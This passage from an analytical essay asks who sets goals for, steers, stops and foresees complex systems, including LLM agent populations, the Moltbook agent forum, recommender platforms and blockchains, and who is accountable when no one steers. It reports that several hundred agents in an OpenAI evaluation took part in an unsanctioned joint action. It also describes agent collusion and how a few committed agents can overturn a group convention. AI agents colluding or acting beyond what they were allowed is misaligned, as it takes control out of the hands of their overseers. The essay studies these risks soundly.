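No one can steer the pools in Dennett's sense. Users can deposit and withdraw money, but no one can make the pools refuse a thief or charge a higher fee. The founders could use the website to steer people towards or away from the pools, as Google can with videos, and this probably mattered more to ordinary users than to North Korean hackers.

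Stopping an immutable contract takes a large coalition, and the only coalition that has clearly done so on Ethereum needed more than a month. The DAO's investors got their money back because the fund's own rules delayed the thief for even longer. If he had been able to sell the ether immediately, there might have been little left to recover. Someone who only wants to stop most people from using a contract can act much faster by targeting its website.

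An immutable contract's code is public and cannot change, and it always does the same thing given the same inputs and blockchain state. Its behavior should therefore be the easiest to predict of all these systems, but someone still has to think of the right input to check. Programmers had discussed the flaw in The DAO before anyone exploited it, but on 12 June 2016, five days before the theft began, one of the fund's creators assured investors that their money was not at risk.

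## Networks of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as searching the web or posting a message. It is harder to predict than a smart contract because the same instructions can lead to different actions from one run to the next. People now let large numbers of these agents interact, and a group of them might develop behaviors that no developer programmed and that tests on a single agent would miss.

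### Agreeing on a letter

The clearest evidence for this comes from a simple game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), published in *Science Advances* in 2025. The researchers set up populations of agents, usually 24, that all ran on the same language model. At each step, software paired two agents at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

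Each agent's prompt listed the agent's last five rounds and instructed it to earn as many points as it could. The prompt described a game with one partner, without mentioning a population or offering any reward for population-wide agreement.

Matches were rare at first, but agents were more likely to reuse a letter that had produced a few. In populations running on three of the four models, every agent was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Populations running on the fourth model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents converged in a similar number of rounds.

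The same letters kept winning, although no letter is better than another and luck should decide the winner, much as it helped decide which songs became hits in the Music Lab. The researchers studied this in a version with only two letters, Q and M. When an agent running on Llama 3.1 had no previous rounds in its prompt, it picked M in 5,079 of 10,000 tests, about what chance would produce. Yet all 40 populations of these agents settled on M. With Llama 3, the agents' first picks slightly favoured Q, by 2,565 to 2,435, and all 40 populations still settled on M.

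The cause is a small asymmetry in how the model responds to past rounds. An agent usually plays whatever its last partner played, but it copies M more reliably than Q. The table gives the figures for Llama 3.1 after two rounds.

| Last two rounds | Picks M if the last partner played M | Picks Q if the last partner played Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, mismatch | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Mismatch, match | 100% | 99.6% |
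| Match, mismatch | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Match, match | 99.9% | 98.9% |

If these eight histories are equally common, an agent's third pick is M 56.3 per cent of the time. M then appears in more of the successful rounds, so later agents copy it more often and its lead grows.

Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias among agents that show none individually, but that is true only of agents with no history. The figures in the table come from giving one agent different histories, so a tester who knew to try this could find the asymmetry without running a population.

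The result also varies with the model and the letters. Populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose M in 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. Populations running on Llama 3 chose F over J by 24 runs to 16, which could easily be luck. The bias is clear for the three Llama models with Q and M, but the data do not support the claim that it appears in every model and with every pair of letters.

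### Changing a settled habit

The researchers also tested how many agents it takes to overturn a convention. They started with populations in which every agent had seen only one letter and then added "committed" agents that always played the other one.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
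| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. At the other extreme, Llama 2 populations gave up M only when committed agents made up two-thirds of the population. In an earlier experiment with people, which Baronchelli helped to run, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

These percentages are rough. The researchers ran each test ten times, or three times for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and real agents rarely meet at random to match letters. But the range suggests there is no standard safe number of hostile agents. To find out how easily a population would tip, someone would have to test that population with the convention in question.

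### A forum for machines

On 28 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion forum like Reddit on which only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. Schlicht says he wrote none of the code and had an AI assistant build the site, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. He also left the assistant, which he named Clawd Clawderberg, to welcome new users and delete spam. Mediafax's *Moltbook* (in Romanian) reports that he told NBC in an interview that he does none of this work himself.

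Within days, agents on Moltbook appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, claimed to be conscious and issued manifestos against humanity. People widely shared screenshots as evidence that machines were organising themselves. Meta agreed to buy the site on 10 March, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026), and the site's creators joined Meta's AI division.

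Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers or servers. An owner writes text files that describe the agent's personality and interests. A feature called the heartbeat then prompts the agent at regular intervals to read the forum, where it may post something. Owners don't have to approve each post, but they can also tell the agent exactly what to say. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that such an agent is more like a programmable persona than an independent actor, though some owners give their agents much more freedom than others.

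People could also easily take part directly. The security company Wiz, in *Hacking Moltbook*, reported that anyone could read and change the site's database, which let outsiders post as any agent. The database showed that about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 agents each. Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026).

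### Telling a timer from a person

The size of a fleet doesn't show who decided what its agents would say. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work this out from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while one that acts when its owner prompts it should post irregularly. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

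For example, gaps between posts of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours average 4 hours and have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.18. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.3. Li counted accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were in the autonomous group, 54.8 per cent in the human-influenced group and the rest in between.

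These labels are doubtful, partly because an agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p, with no human involved. In the long run, its CoV will be √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the times it wakes would have a CoV of 0.71, too irregular to be labelled autonomous. If its computer were also switched off now and then, its CoV could exceed 1.

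The method can also err in the other direction, by classifying a person's scheduled spam as autonomous. The typical account in Li's autonomous group posted about 11 times a day, but an agent that checks the site every four hours visits only six times a day. Either these accounts often posted more than once per visit or many of them weren't following the four-hour heartbeat.

Li's main check on the method used a shutdown. Moltbook went offline after the security breach and cancelled every agent's login key, so Li expected the two groups to return at different times. But the paper contradicts itself about which group came back first. It also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, while the start and end times it reports are almost 68 hours apart.

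The most quoted finding is that none of six viral themes, including Crustafarianism and the claims of consciousness, began with a clearly autonomous account. This is less striking than it sounds, because Li could classify the timing of only four of the six accounts that posted first, and four classifiable accounts chosen at random would have about an even chance of including no autonomous ones (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

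Other details in the same paper are better evidence of human influence. Moltbook's own instruction file had suggested that agents share something they had helped "your human" with, and 17 per cent of posts before the shutdown used phrases such as "my human". Reporters took these phrases as a sign of how agents regarded their owners. Four accounts also wrote about a third of the comments that Li first collected, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that one person or group was running them.

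### What the posts have in common with ours

Larger studies have looked for patterns across the whole forum. Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. A few accounts and posts got most of the activity, and attention to a post faded much as it does on human forums. Unlike on human forums, a post's upvotes did not grow in proportion to the size of its discussion.

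These similarities don't show that the agents organised themselves. A few busy accounts might result from how agents respond to one another, or just from a few busy owners. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that had posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about once every three and a half minutes around the clock. Software must have done most of that posting, but a person may well have told it to. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) nonetheless treats Moltbook as a society with no human users in the interaction loop, which is hard to reconcile with what Wiz found.

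Moltbook has since become less strange. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an analysis by the Brazilian business magazine Exame, sampled 24,538 posts up to 1 October. Crustafarianism came up in 16.7 per cent of the early posts and 0.7 per cent of those from June to September. Posts about how to make agents work rose from 15.7 to 27.6 per cent. Ten accounts wrote 52 per cent of the recent posts, whereas the ten busiest accounts during the viral phase wrote 6 per cent.

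No one knows how much of Moltbook's apparent self-organisation was prompted by people. Most likely, software wrote most of the text and people chose many of the subjects, including some that made headlines. TechRadar cites a CNBC report that each post seemed to result from explicit human direction, but that goes too far, because the heartbeat is designed to make such direction unnecessary.

### Planning for groups of agents

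In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reported that several hundred agents in an OpenAI evaluation had taken part in an unsanctioned joint action.

Lewis Hammond and colleagues had already classified the risks in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). They distinguish three kinds of failure by how the agents' goals relate:

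- Miscoordination happens when agents have compatible goals but get in each other's way. Two delivery robots might block a corridor because each keeps stepping aside in the same direction.
- Conflict happens when agents' goals clash and the struggle harms them or others.
- Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

They also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and weak security. Emergent agency means a group acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.

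The letter game doesn't fit neatly into any of the three failures, because the agents coordinated well. The danger would come from a harmful convention, or from an attacker who learned how few agents it takes to replace a good convention.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind take emergent agency further. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might first appear in a network of agents, none of which is that capable by itself. Much safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single model. In such a network, one agent could divide up a research project and pass the pieces to others that search archives, run statistics or write code. This resembles Dennett's committee of narrow specialists, though he was explaining how a mind works rather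 than predicting how one might arise.

If they are right, testing each model before release would miss the most important risks. They propose that agents trade services inside controlled markets, with audits, reputations and limits on contact with the outside economy. Such a market would need an operator with the power to set its rules and exclude agents that break them, so the proposal relies partly on putting someone in charge of a network that nobody runs.

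The forecast depends on networks of specialists improving faster than single models. That may not happen, since a developer with a very strong model can run many copies of it. A group of copies could still surprise its developer, as the letter game shows, but at least one company would be responsible for training every copy.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues focus on the systems around agents, which they compare to the shared protocols that make it reasonably safe to use a bank's website. Their proposals would help people trace an agent's actions to a user or company, shape how agents interact, and detect and undo harm. For example, an agent could carry an identifier that links it to its user, and a service could offer a way to reverse the agent's transactions.

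Identifiers would be useful on a platform like Moltbook, where Exame reports that only 7.3 per cent of the 2.92 million registered agents were verified and linked to a person. They would also have to be hard to steal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone with one of the exposed keys could have acted as the agent it belonged to. Even a perfect identifier would show only whose agent posted a message, not whether the owner had asked for it.

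### A developer, a host and a user

Some person or company can always change what an AI agent does or switch it off, because somebody trained the model, somebody runs it on a computer and somebody gave it a task. Agents may therefore seem to pose no new problem of control. Moltbook's terms now rely on this reasoning. Since Meta bought the site, they have made users "solely responsible" for their agents, whether or not the agents act autonomously, according to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*.

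The reply is right about individual agents, with one exception. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama, it can't take back the copies, though whoever runs a copy can still turn it off.

It is less convincing about groups. In the Llama 3.1 version of the letter game, Meta developed the model, the company Hugging Face hosted it, and the researchers were the users. None of them chose M. The researchers could have stopped the game at any time, but even with complete access to every agent, they had to run it to find out how it would turn out. On Moltbook, thousands of users each have authority over only their own agents.

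In the letter game, the researchers set each agent's goal but not the convention the agents adopted. On Moltbook, owners can likewise decide what their own agents pursue, and the company influences the whole forum through its suggested topics and rules, but no one has given all the agents a shared goal.

An owner can steer an agent by rewriting its files, but needs many agents to have much effect on the forum. The four accounts on 5 February show that one person or group may be able to have that effect for a day. Meta has much more power, though it doesn't always seem to use it. Exame found three accounts posting about every three minutes, despite a public limit of one every 30 minutes, and couldn't tell whether they were allowed to exceed it.

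Moltbook's operator showed that it could stop the platform when it took the site offline and cancelled every key within a week of opening. This ended the agents' conversation there, but they could keep running on their owners' computers and meet somewhere else. If agents dealt with one another directly, without a shared site, stopping them would require many hosts to act together, as with a blockchain.

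Foreseeing what a group of agents will do may be the hardest test. Developers can simulate a population before releasing an agent, and simulating 24 copies that choose between two letters takes little computing power. Real networks are harder to simulate because they mix different models, and the agents' owners keep changing the instructions. Even in the letter game, stopping a simulation early could mislead. Llama 3.1 agents chose M only 48.7 per cent of the time on their second pick, so a tester who stopped there would, if anything, have predicted Q.

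## Where control was found in the seven cases

Someone, or some process such as natural selection, set goals in all seven systems, and someone could usually stop at least part of each one. Fewer people could steer the systems, and hardly anyone could predict what they would do.

| Case | Sets the goal | Steers | Stops | Foresees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant colony | Natural selection | No ant, but a researcher at the nest entrance | The same researcher | An observer, a few minutes ahead |
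| Brain | Evolution, learning and other people, though the person can refuse | The person, through specialised regions | The person, for many actions; an anaesthetist, for consciousness | An experimenter, for averages |
| YouTube | Google | Google, more reliably by upload date than by content | Google | Google, better for one viewer than for the whole site |
| Facebook and X | The owners | The owners, for categories that software can recognise | The owners, at a commercial cost | The owners, poorly |
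| Automated markets | Each firm, for its own program | Rarely anyone | The exchange | Almost no one, unless the rules are few and public |
| Blockchain protocols | The founders; later the token holders, where they keep a vote | No one, once a contract is immutable | A large coalition | Anyone who thinks of the right input to check |
| Networks of AI agents | Each owner, for their own agents | The site's operator, in part | The site's operator, on that site only | No one, without running the network |

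On YouTube, Facebook and X, one company passes the first three tests, at least in part. In markets and networks of AI agents, each participant sets a goal for its own program and nobody sets one for the whole. Local interactions produce much of the behaviour in all seven systems, so they don't explain this difference. The companies differ because they own the infrastructure through which every participant has to act, and they have reasons to favour some outcomes over others. A stock exchange also owns such infrastructure and can stop trading, but its job is not to choose the price.

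### From "no part" to "no one"

The claim that nobody is in charge can mean that no part of a system directs the whole, or that no one controls the system. A system with no directing part can still be controlled from outside. For example, the researcher at the nest entrance is not part of the colony, but she can lower its foraging within minutes.

A company may likewise control a recommender from outside it. Counting the company as part of the platform doesn't support the bolder claim, because the design of recommenders doesn't rule out the company directing the whole. Whether Google or Meta does so is a factual question, and much of the evidence about YouTube and Facebook suggests that they do.

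The inference also doesn't account for control by groups. Enough Ethereum users acted together to take back the money stolen from The DAO, which none of them could have done alone.

The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who has studied the people who build music recommenders, argued in 2018 that anyone who can't see a human in the loop should look for a bigger loop. One of his examples is Brad, an engineer whose software generated endless playlists from a song or an artist. Brad adjusted the weight of features such as tempo and popularity, then listened to the result. If he liked it, he asked a teammate to listen, then the whole team and its product manager. A version that passed these tests went to the rest of the company and to small groups of users before its full release. At every stage, Brad could go back and change the settings because of someone's reaction.

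Seaver also discusses a mistake from 2015, when Google Photos labelled a picture of Jacky Alciné, a Black programmer, and his friend as "gorillas". Alciné complained on Twitter, a Google manager replied within hours, and the label was gone by the next day. According to a later press report, Google had simply blocked the software from labelling most non-human primates. Seaver points out that treating the algorithm as autonomous cannot explain this change, because people at Google noticed a problem, decided what would count as a solution and imposed it.

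This is a good answer to Dyson, who wrote that we are fooling ourselves if we imagine individuals "still behind the curtain somewhere", because Seaver met such people. But finding people in a system doesn't show that they control it. People built five of the seven systems, so looking for a bigger loop in those five will always turn up somebody. Social Science Space (2018), introducing an interview with Seaver, reports that the coders he met often worked on small pieces and felt remote from the whole. Seaver also mentions the moderators who remove obscene posts and have very little power over the platforms they work for.

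Seaver's argument works best for recommenders that staff constantly adjust and much less well for a contract whose founders have given up their keys.

### A goal from outside, actions from inside

Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman have a better defence than the absence of a controller inside the system: even if a company sets the goal, the system selects its own actions, and its effective goal may drift. Google can set a goal of more watch time without knowing which videos will produce it or what kind of viewing will result.

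Their 2021 paper adds that a recommender has to keep attracting participants because it runs on their choices. They compare this to autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing, such as a cell, keeps producing its own parts. If the comparison holds, a recommender will tend to retain people whatever objective its designers wrote down. This tendency is hard to distinguish from the effect of a company wanting to retain people. A company can also resist it to some extent, as Facebook did in 2018 when it accepted that people would spend less time on the site.

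Drift is a more serious problem. Facebook's metric stayed the same while publishers and parties learned to raise it by provoking arguments, so a high score came to mean something different. Still, an operator loses control through drift only if it happens faster than the operator can notice and correct it. At Facebook, staff noticed fairly early, but their managers were slow to act.

An operator can still have control when the system picks its own actions. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and cyberneticist, distinguished a controller from a regulator in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The controller picks a target, and the regulator chooses actions that will reach it despite disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome without choosing a single action. An operator that lets software choose the videos loses control if the software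 is bad at reaching the target, or if the target was a poor description of what the operator wanted.

### How much an operator can regulate

Ashby also derived a limit on how good any regulator can be, which he called the law of requisite variety. Variety means the number of different states something can be in. Ashby imagined a table in which a disturbance determines the row, the regulator sees the disturbance and chooses the column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. He assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always responds the same way, each disturbance produces a different outcome.

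With r disturbances and c responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. This is because each response produces a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so the regulator can produce that outcome for at most c of the r disturbances. Covering all r disturbances therefore takes at least r/c outcomes.

Suppose the sun can warm a greenhouse to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 degrees above its target temperature. The gardener can see how warm the day will be, and each vent position removes a fixed number of degrees. The table gives the final temperature relative to the target.

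| Warming by the sun | Vents remove 2 or 5 | Vents remove 1, 3 or 5 | Vents remove 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Two positions leave three possible temperatures, and three positions leave two. The gardener needs all six to hold the temperature constant. Ashby usually measured variety in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction:

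V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

In base 2, two vent positions give 2.58 − 1 = 1.58, which is the logarithm of three.

Two vent positions are still enough to keep the greenhouse within one degree of the target, and if all six kinds of day are equally common, the average temperature is exactly on target. Even a vent that always removes 3 degrees would lower the average from 3.5 degrees above the target to 0.5, although six temperatures would still be possible. Ashby's law limits how much a regulator can reduce the number of different outcomes, but a regulator with few responses can still move the average or narrow the range.

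An operator of a large platform is in a similar position. A ranking weight is like the vent that never moves. Facebook can change the weight to shift the average of what people see, but the weight doesn't respond to individuals, so it doesn't determine what a particular person will see or how she will react. A ban on some kind of post works as a limit. To determine every outcome, the company would need a suitable response to each combination of post, user and moment.

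Some rules need very little variety. Google's rule limiting videos to the past week needs only two responses, allow and block, so a program can enforce it every time. But the program also needs enough information to select the right response. Ashby showed that the information a regulator receives limits how much variety it can suppress, so a gardener who couldn't tell a hot day from a cool one would gain nothing from six vent positions. Software can easily read an upload date, but it is much worse at judging whether a post will start a bitter argument, and people who want to start one can change their wording.

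People often cite a stronger version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that this is not true in general, because a system may absorb some disturbances by itself. If thick walls kept the greenhouse at the same temperature on two different kinds of day, the gardener would have one fewer kind of day to deal with. The page's example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet usually finds food and escapes poison in complicated surroundings. So having a billion users does not by itself put a platform beyond control.

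Ashby wrote that Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power", though he conceded that this had yet to be tested. This seems the wrong way to count, because a dictator with obedient officials has thousands of regulators working towards his targets, and by Ashby's own distinction their variety adds to his control. The same is true of a chief executive with engineers and software, as long as they have enough information and work towards the target they are given.

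Later work connected steering a system with foreseeing what it will do. In *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved that, under broad conditions, a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must match the structure of the system it regulates, and so be a model of it. Most operators can get by with less than the best possible regulator. The Chicago exchange could pause trading without a model of why prices were falling, but a pause is a very crude way to influence a price.

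### Testing the likeness to ants and brains

The 2021 paper's comparison of platforms with ant colonies and brains is sound as a description of how platforms work. It can be used to identify who has control only if platforms also resemble colonies and brains in several other ways.

The goals have quite different origins. Ants cannot revise a goal inherited from natural selection, though people can often set one aside. A company's executives can choose a new metric at a meeting and have engineers implement it within weeks.

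The parts of a platform also share far fewer interests than ants in a colony or neurons in a body. Harvester ant workers depend on the queen to produce the next generation, and neurons live or die with the body, so both mostly gain when the whole does well. Cristianini and colleagues gave the example of a colony choosing a good site for a new nest, where all the ants then live. But when a recommender increases advertising revenue, the viewers don't get a share, and the 2021 paper itself states that users and systems can have different goals.

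This difference may support the case that platforms are hard to control. Political parties studied Facebook's ranking and changed what they posted, whereas ants do not work out that a researcher is holding back their nestmates and change their behaviour to defeat her. A platform's operator therefore has to regulate people who may be trying to get around the regulation.

Ownership counts strongly against comparing platforms to ant colonies or brains. Nobody owns a wild ant colony or another person's brain, but shareholders own Google and Meta, and the companies own or rent the computers that run their platforms. Ethereum is closer to a colony in this respect, because its nodes have many owners. So is a market in which no firm owns its rivals' programs, although the exchange owns the venue where they trade.

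The companies also have an off switch, and nothing inside an ant colony corresponds to it. An outsider can stop ants from foraging, but has to intervene physically and keep doing so, while Google can turn off YouTube's recommendations from its own offices. On Ethereum the nearest equivalent is an agreement among thousands of people, so Ethereum resembles a colony more closely than YouTube does. YouTube, the main example in the 2021 paper, is therefore one of the less suitable platforms for the comparison. A market during a crash, or a group of agents settling on a letter, would have fitted better.

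### Is the purpose of a system what it does?

Whether a platform's goal has drifted depends on what counts as its goal, and here the 2021 paper relies on Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. Beer (2002), in *What is cybernetics?*, an address at a Spanish university, was the paper's source for it. In a passage quoted by Nelhage (2025), Beer called the maxim "bald fact" and a better starting point than assumptions about good intentions. Harish (2022), in *A Constructivist’s View of POSIWID*, quotes his reason, that it is pointless to claim a system exists to do something it consistently fails to do. (POSIWID is an abbreviation of the maxim.)

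Dash (2024), in *Systems*, goes further and recommends starting from the assumption that a system was designed to produce exactly the results it does.

In April 2025 Scott Alexander attacked the maxim on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that if it were true, a cancer hospital's purpose would be to cure two-thirds of its patients, and the New York bus system's purpose would be to emit carbon dioxide. The hospital tries to cure every patient but can't, because cancer is hard to cure, and the buses' emissions are a side effect. Alexander complained that people mostly use the maxim to accuse whoever runs a system of wanting its worst result.

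In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander answered replies with a useful test of whether an outcome is a system's purpose. A hospital would probably adopt a cheap, easy policy that cured more patients. If its cure rate rose to 70 per cent, it would never adopt a policy to bring the rate back down to 66. The hospital's behaviour is therefore predictable from the purpose "cure as many as possible" but not from "cure two-thirds". The same test distinguishes viewing time, which a video site pursues, from the electricity it uses. Google would welcome a way to use less power and would not then look for ways to use more.

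Aashish Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System*, defends a limited version of the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. He argues that goals belong to individuals, while purposes belong to systems, whose founders, managers and staff may all want different things. He thinks we can reasonably infer a system's purpose from its results when they come from its incentives rather than from the difficulty of the task. For example, a civil service that says it wants rapid innovation but rewards its staff for caution could get different results by changing what it rewards, whereas a hospital cannot cure all cancers by reorganising itself.

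Reddy also allows that a system's purpose can match one person's goal if that person has a lot of control over the system. One therefore has to know how much control Google has over YouTube before deciding whether YouTube's purpose is Google's. This means the maxim can't be used as evidence that Google has no control.

Nelhage says people use the maxim either as advice to study a system's actual behaviour rather than what anyone says about it, or to express a suspicion that persistent harm reveals a hidden motive. Cristianini and colleagues need only the advice, which is good but doesn't identify who could change the behaviour. An engineer who finds that a recommender promotes angry posts still has to find out whether anyone wanted this and whether anyone can stop it.

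Alexander accepts that the maxim makes sense for a system that nobody designed and contains no humans. That describes the ant colony well but not the platforms. One of his readers, Leah Libresco Sargeant, suggested asking whether a system would switch to producing the good result without the bad one if it could. Alexander worried that the question has no clear answer when the people in charge disagree. It is clearer when asked about particular people. Facebook's leaders could have given angry reactions less weight but delayed for over a year, which suggests that they did not want the anger but cared more about other things. During the Flash Crash, no trader could have kept the market's benefits while preventing the fall, so no one could have answered the question.

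### The system as the agent

Another possibility is that a platform is itself an agent, and that looking for a person behind it is a mistake. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a well-known defence of group agents in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, based partly on a puzzle about voting. Suppose three moderators must remove a post if it is both false and harmful, and otherwise keep it.

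| | Is it false? | Is it harmful? | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each moderator is consistent, the majority views conflict. Most moderators think the post is false and most think it is harmful, yet most want to keep it. To follow its own rule, the panel has to overrule the majority on at least one of these questions. If it votes only on falsity and harm, it will remove a post that two of its three members would keep. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can have attitudes of its own, which may differ from those of most of its members.

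List (2021) compares such groups with AI in *Group agency and artificial intelligence*. Corporations and AI systems can both be non-human agents that pursue goals and affect society. He tentatively argues that some AI systems could, like corporations, meet the conditions for being responsible agents. He is more cautious about their moral status, and says the case for a stronger moral status would depend on their becoming conscious, which remains very hypothetical.

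On List and Pettit's account, Google is a better candidate for a group agent than the combined system of YouTube's recommender and its viewers, because a company has procedures for forming policies and dealing with conflicts between them. A billion viewers have no shared procedure for deciding what they believe, and the recommender can suggest two contradictory videos without malfunctioning. The combined system is an agent by the 2021 paper's definition, but that definition is broad enough to include a thermostat.

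Some philosophers doubt that groups are agents. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how people came to coordinate their intentions. If coordination among individuals can explain everything a group does, there may be no need to count the group as another agent. List and Pettit can reply that the panel's decision still differs from what most of its members wanted, so describing each member's opinion would leave out the rule that produced the decision.

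Even if a platform is an agent, someone else may control it, as with an employee or a soldier who follows orders. Calling YouTube an agent therefore doesn't settle how much control Google has, and it could distract people from asking. Philosophers have begun to discuss mixed groups of people and machines directly. The agenda for the University of Oxford workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) opens with a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a group can be blameworthy, followed by one by Toni Erskine on how to avoid putting responsibility in the wrong place.

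## Who is held accountable when no one steers

People usually excuse someone who could not have prevented a harm or could not have known about it. Aristotle allowed both excuses in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he assigns blame to voluntary acts and calls an act involuntary if it comes about by force or through ignorance. Philosophers now speak of a control condition and a knowledge condition for blame. Everyone who works on a system that few people can steer and hardly anyone can predict seems to have both excuses.

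Under the four tests, a person who can't steer or stop a system has a claim to the first excuse, and one who can't foresee what it will do has a claim to the second. Setting the goal is harder to match to either excuse. Someone can choose a goal without knowing how a system will pursue it, and it is debatable how much she should answer for just because she chose the goal.

### Many hands and learning machines

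Governments had this problem long before they used software. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson pointed out that so many officials contribute to a policy that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. He called this the problem of many hands. Blaming whoever is at the top can punish a minister for something she never knew about. If the whole organisation is blamed instead, officials who objected to the policy are treated the same as those who pushed it through. Thompson preferred to judge each official separately, by asking whether something she did or failed to do contributed to the result, and whether she acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

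By this standard, someone at Facebook was to blame for the harm done by its delay in cutting the weight of angry reactions. Staff had proposed the cut, so whoever dropped the plan knew about the problem and could have acted, even if outsiders can't name them.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and added three barriers. People treat bugs as inevitable, so no one seems at fault for them. They also blame the computer. And software companies claim the rights of owners while their licences disclaim liability for what the software does. One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, some of them fatal. Its software had errors, but its maker had also left out mechanical safeguards that earlier models had. These three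 barriers come from habits and contracts, so people could remove them. Nissenbaum proposed clearer standards of care and stricter liability.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create responsibility gaps, meaning harms for which no one meets the usual conditions of blame. We hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they can know how it will behave and can control it. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on what it learns after it leaves the factory, so neither of them can predict it, even in principle. Blaming them would therefore be unjust, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Matthias thought society had to accept such gaps or give up the machines, and that giving them up was unrealistic.

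A common reply is that people can be responsible for losing control. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame him for driving at all. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace the blame back to an earlier choice. Similarly, a company that releases a program whose behavior it can't predict usually knows this, and can be at fault for releasing it.

Tracing works only if the earlier choice was careless, which depends on what the company could have expected. The choice can be careless even if the company didn't know the details, as long as it had good reason to expect harm of that kind. The researchers who ran the letter game could not tell which letter their agents would settle on, but they could expect the agents to settle on one. Matthias's gap remains for kinds of harm that no careful person would have thought to look for.

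### Hiding behind a process

Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) think that some apparent gaps in responsibility hide someone who is responsible. They say a person launders her agency when she hands an action over to a technology or process and lets it obscure her responsibility, so that others don't ask her to account for it. A money launderer similarly passes money through a legitimate business to hide where it came from.

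In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that advertisers on Facebook could target people in a category called "Jew hater". No employee had written the category; software had built it from what users typed in their profiles. But people at Facebook had decided to let software create categories and to sell access to them without checking each one. In Houston, the school district judged teachers partly by a score that a private company calculated from pupils' test results. The company kept its formula secret, so teachers whose jobs were at risk couldn't check their scores, but it was the district that had chosen to use them.

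In a responsibility gap nobody is to blame, whereas in agency laundering somebody is to blame but avoids the question. The two can sound the same from outside because in either case a spokesperson says that the algorithm did it. Telling them apart requires finding out what the people involved could have known and done, which the tests of control are meant to establish.

Delegating a decision becomes laundering when it prevents people from holding the decider to account, so not everyone who follows a procedure is doing this. For example, a hospital that allocates a scarce drug by lottery, says so and defends the lottery has concealed nothing.

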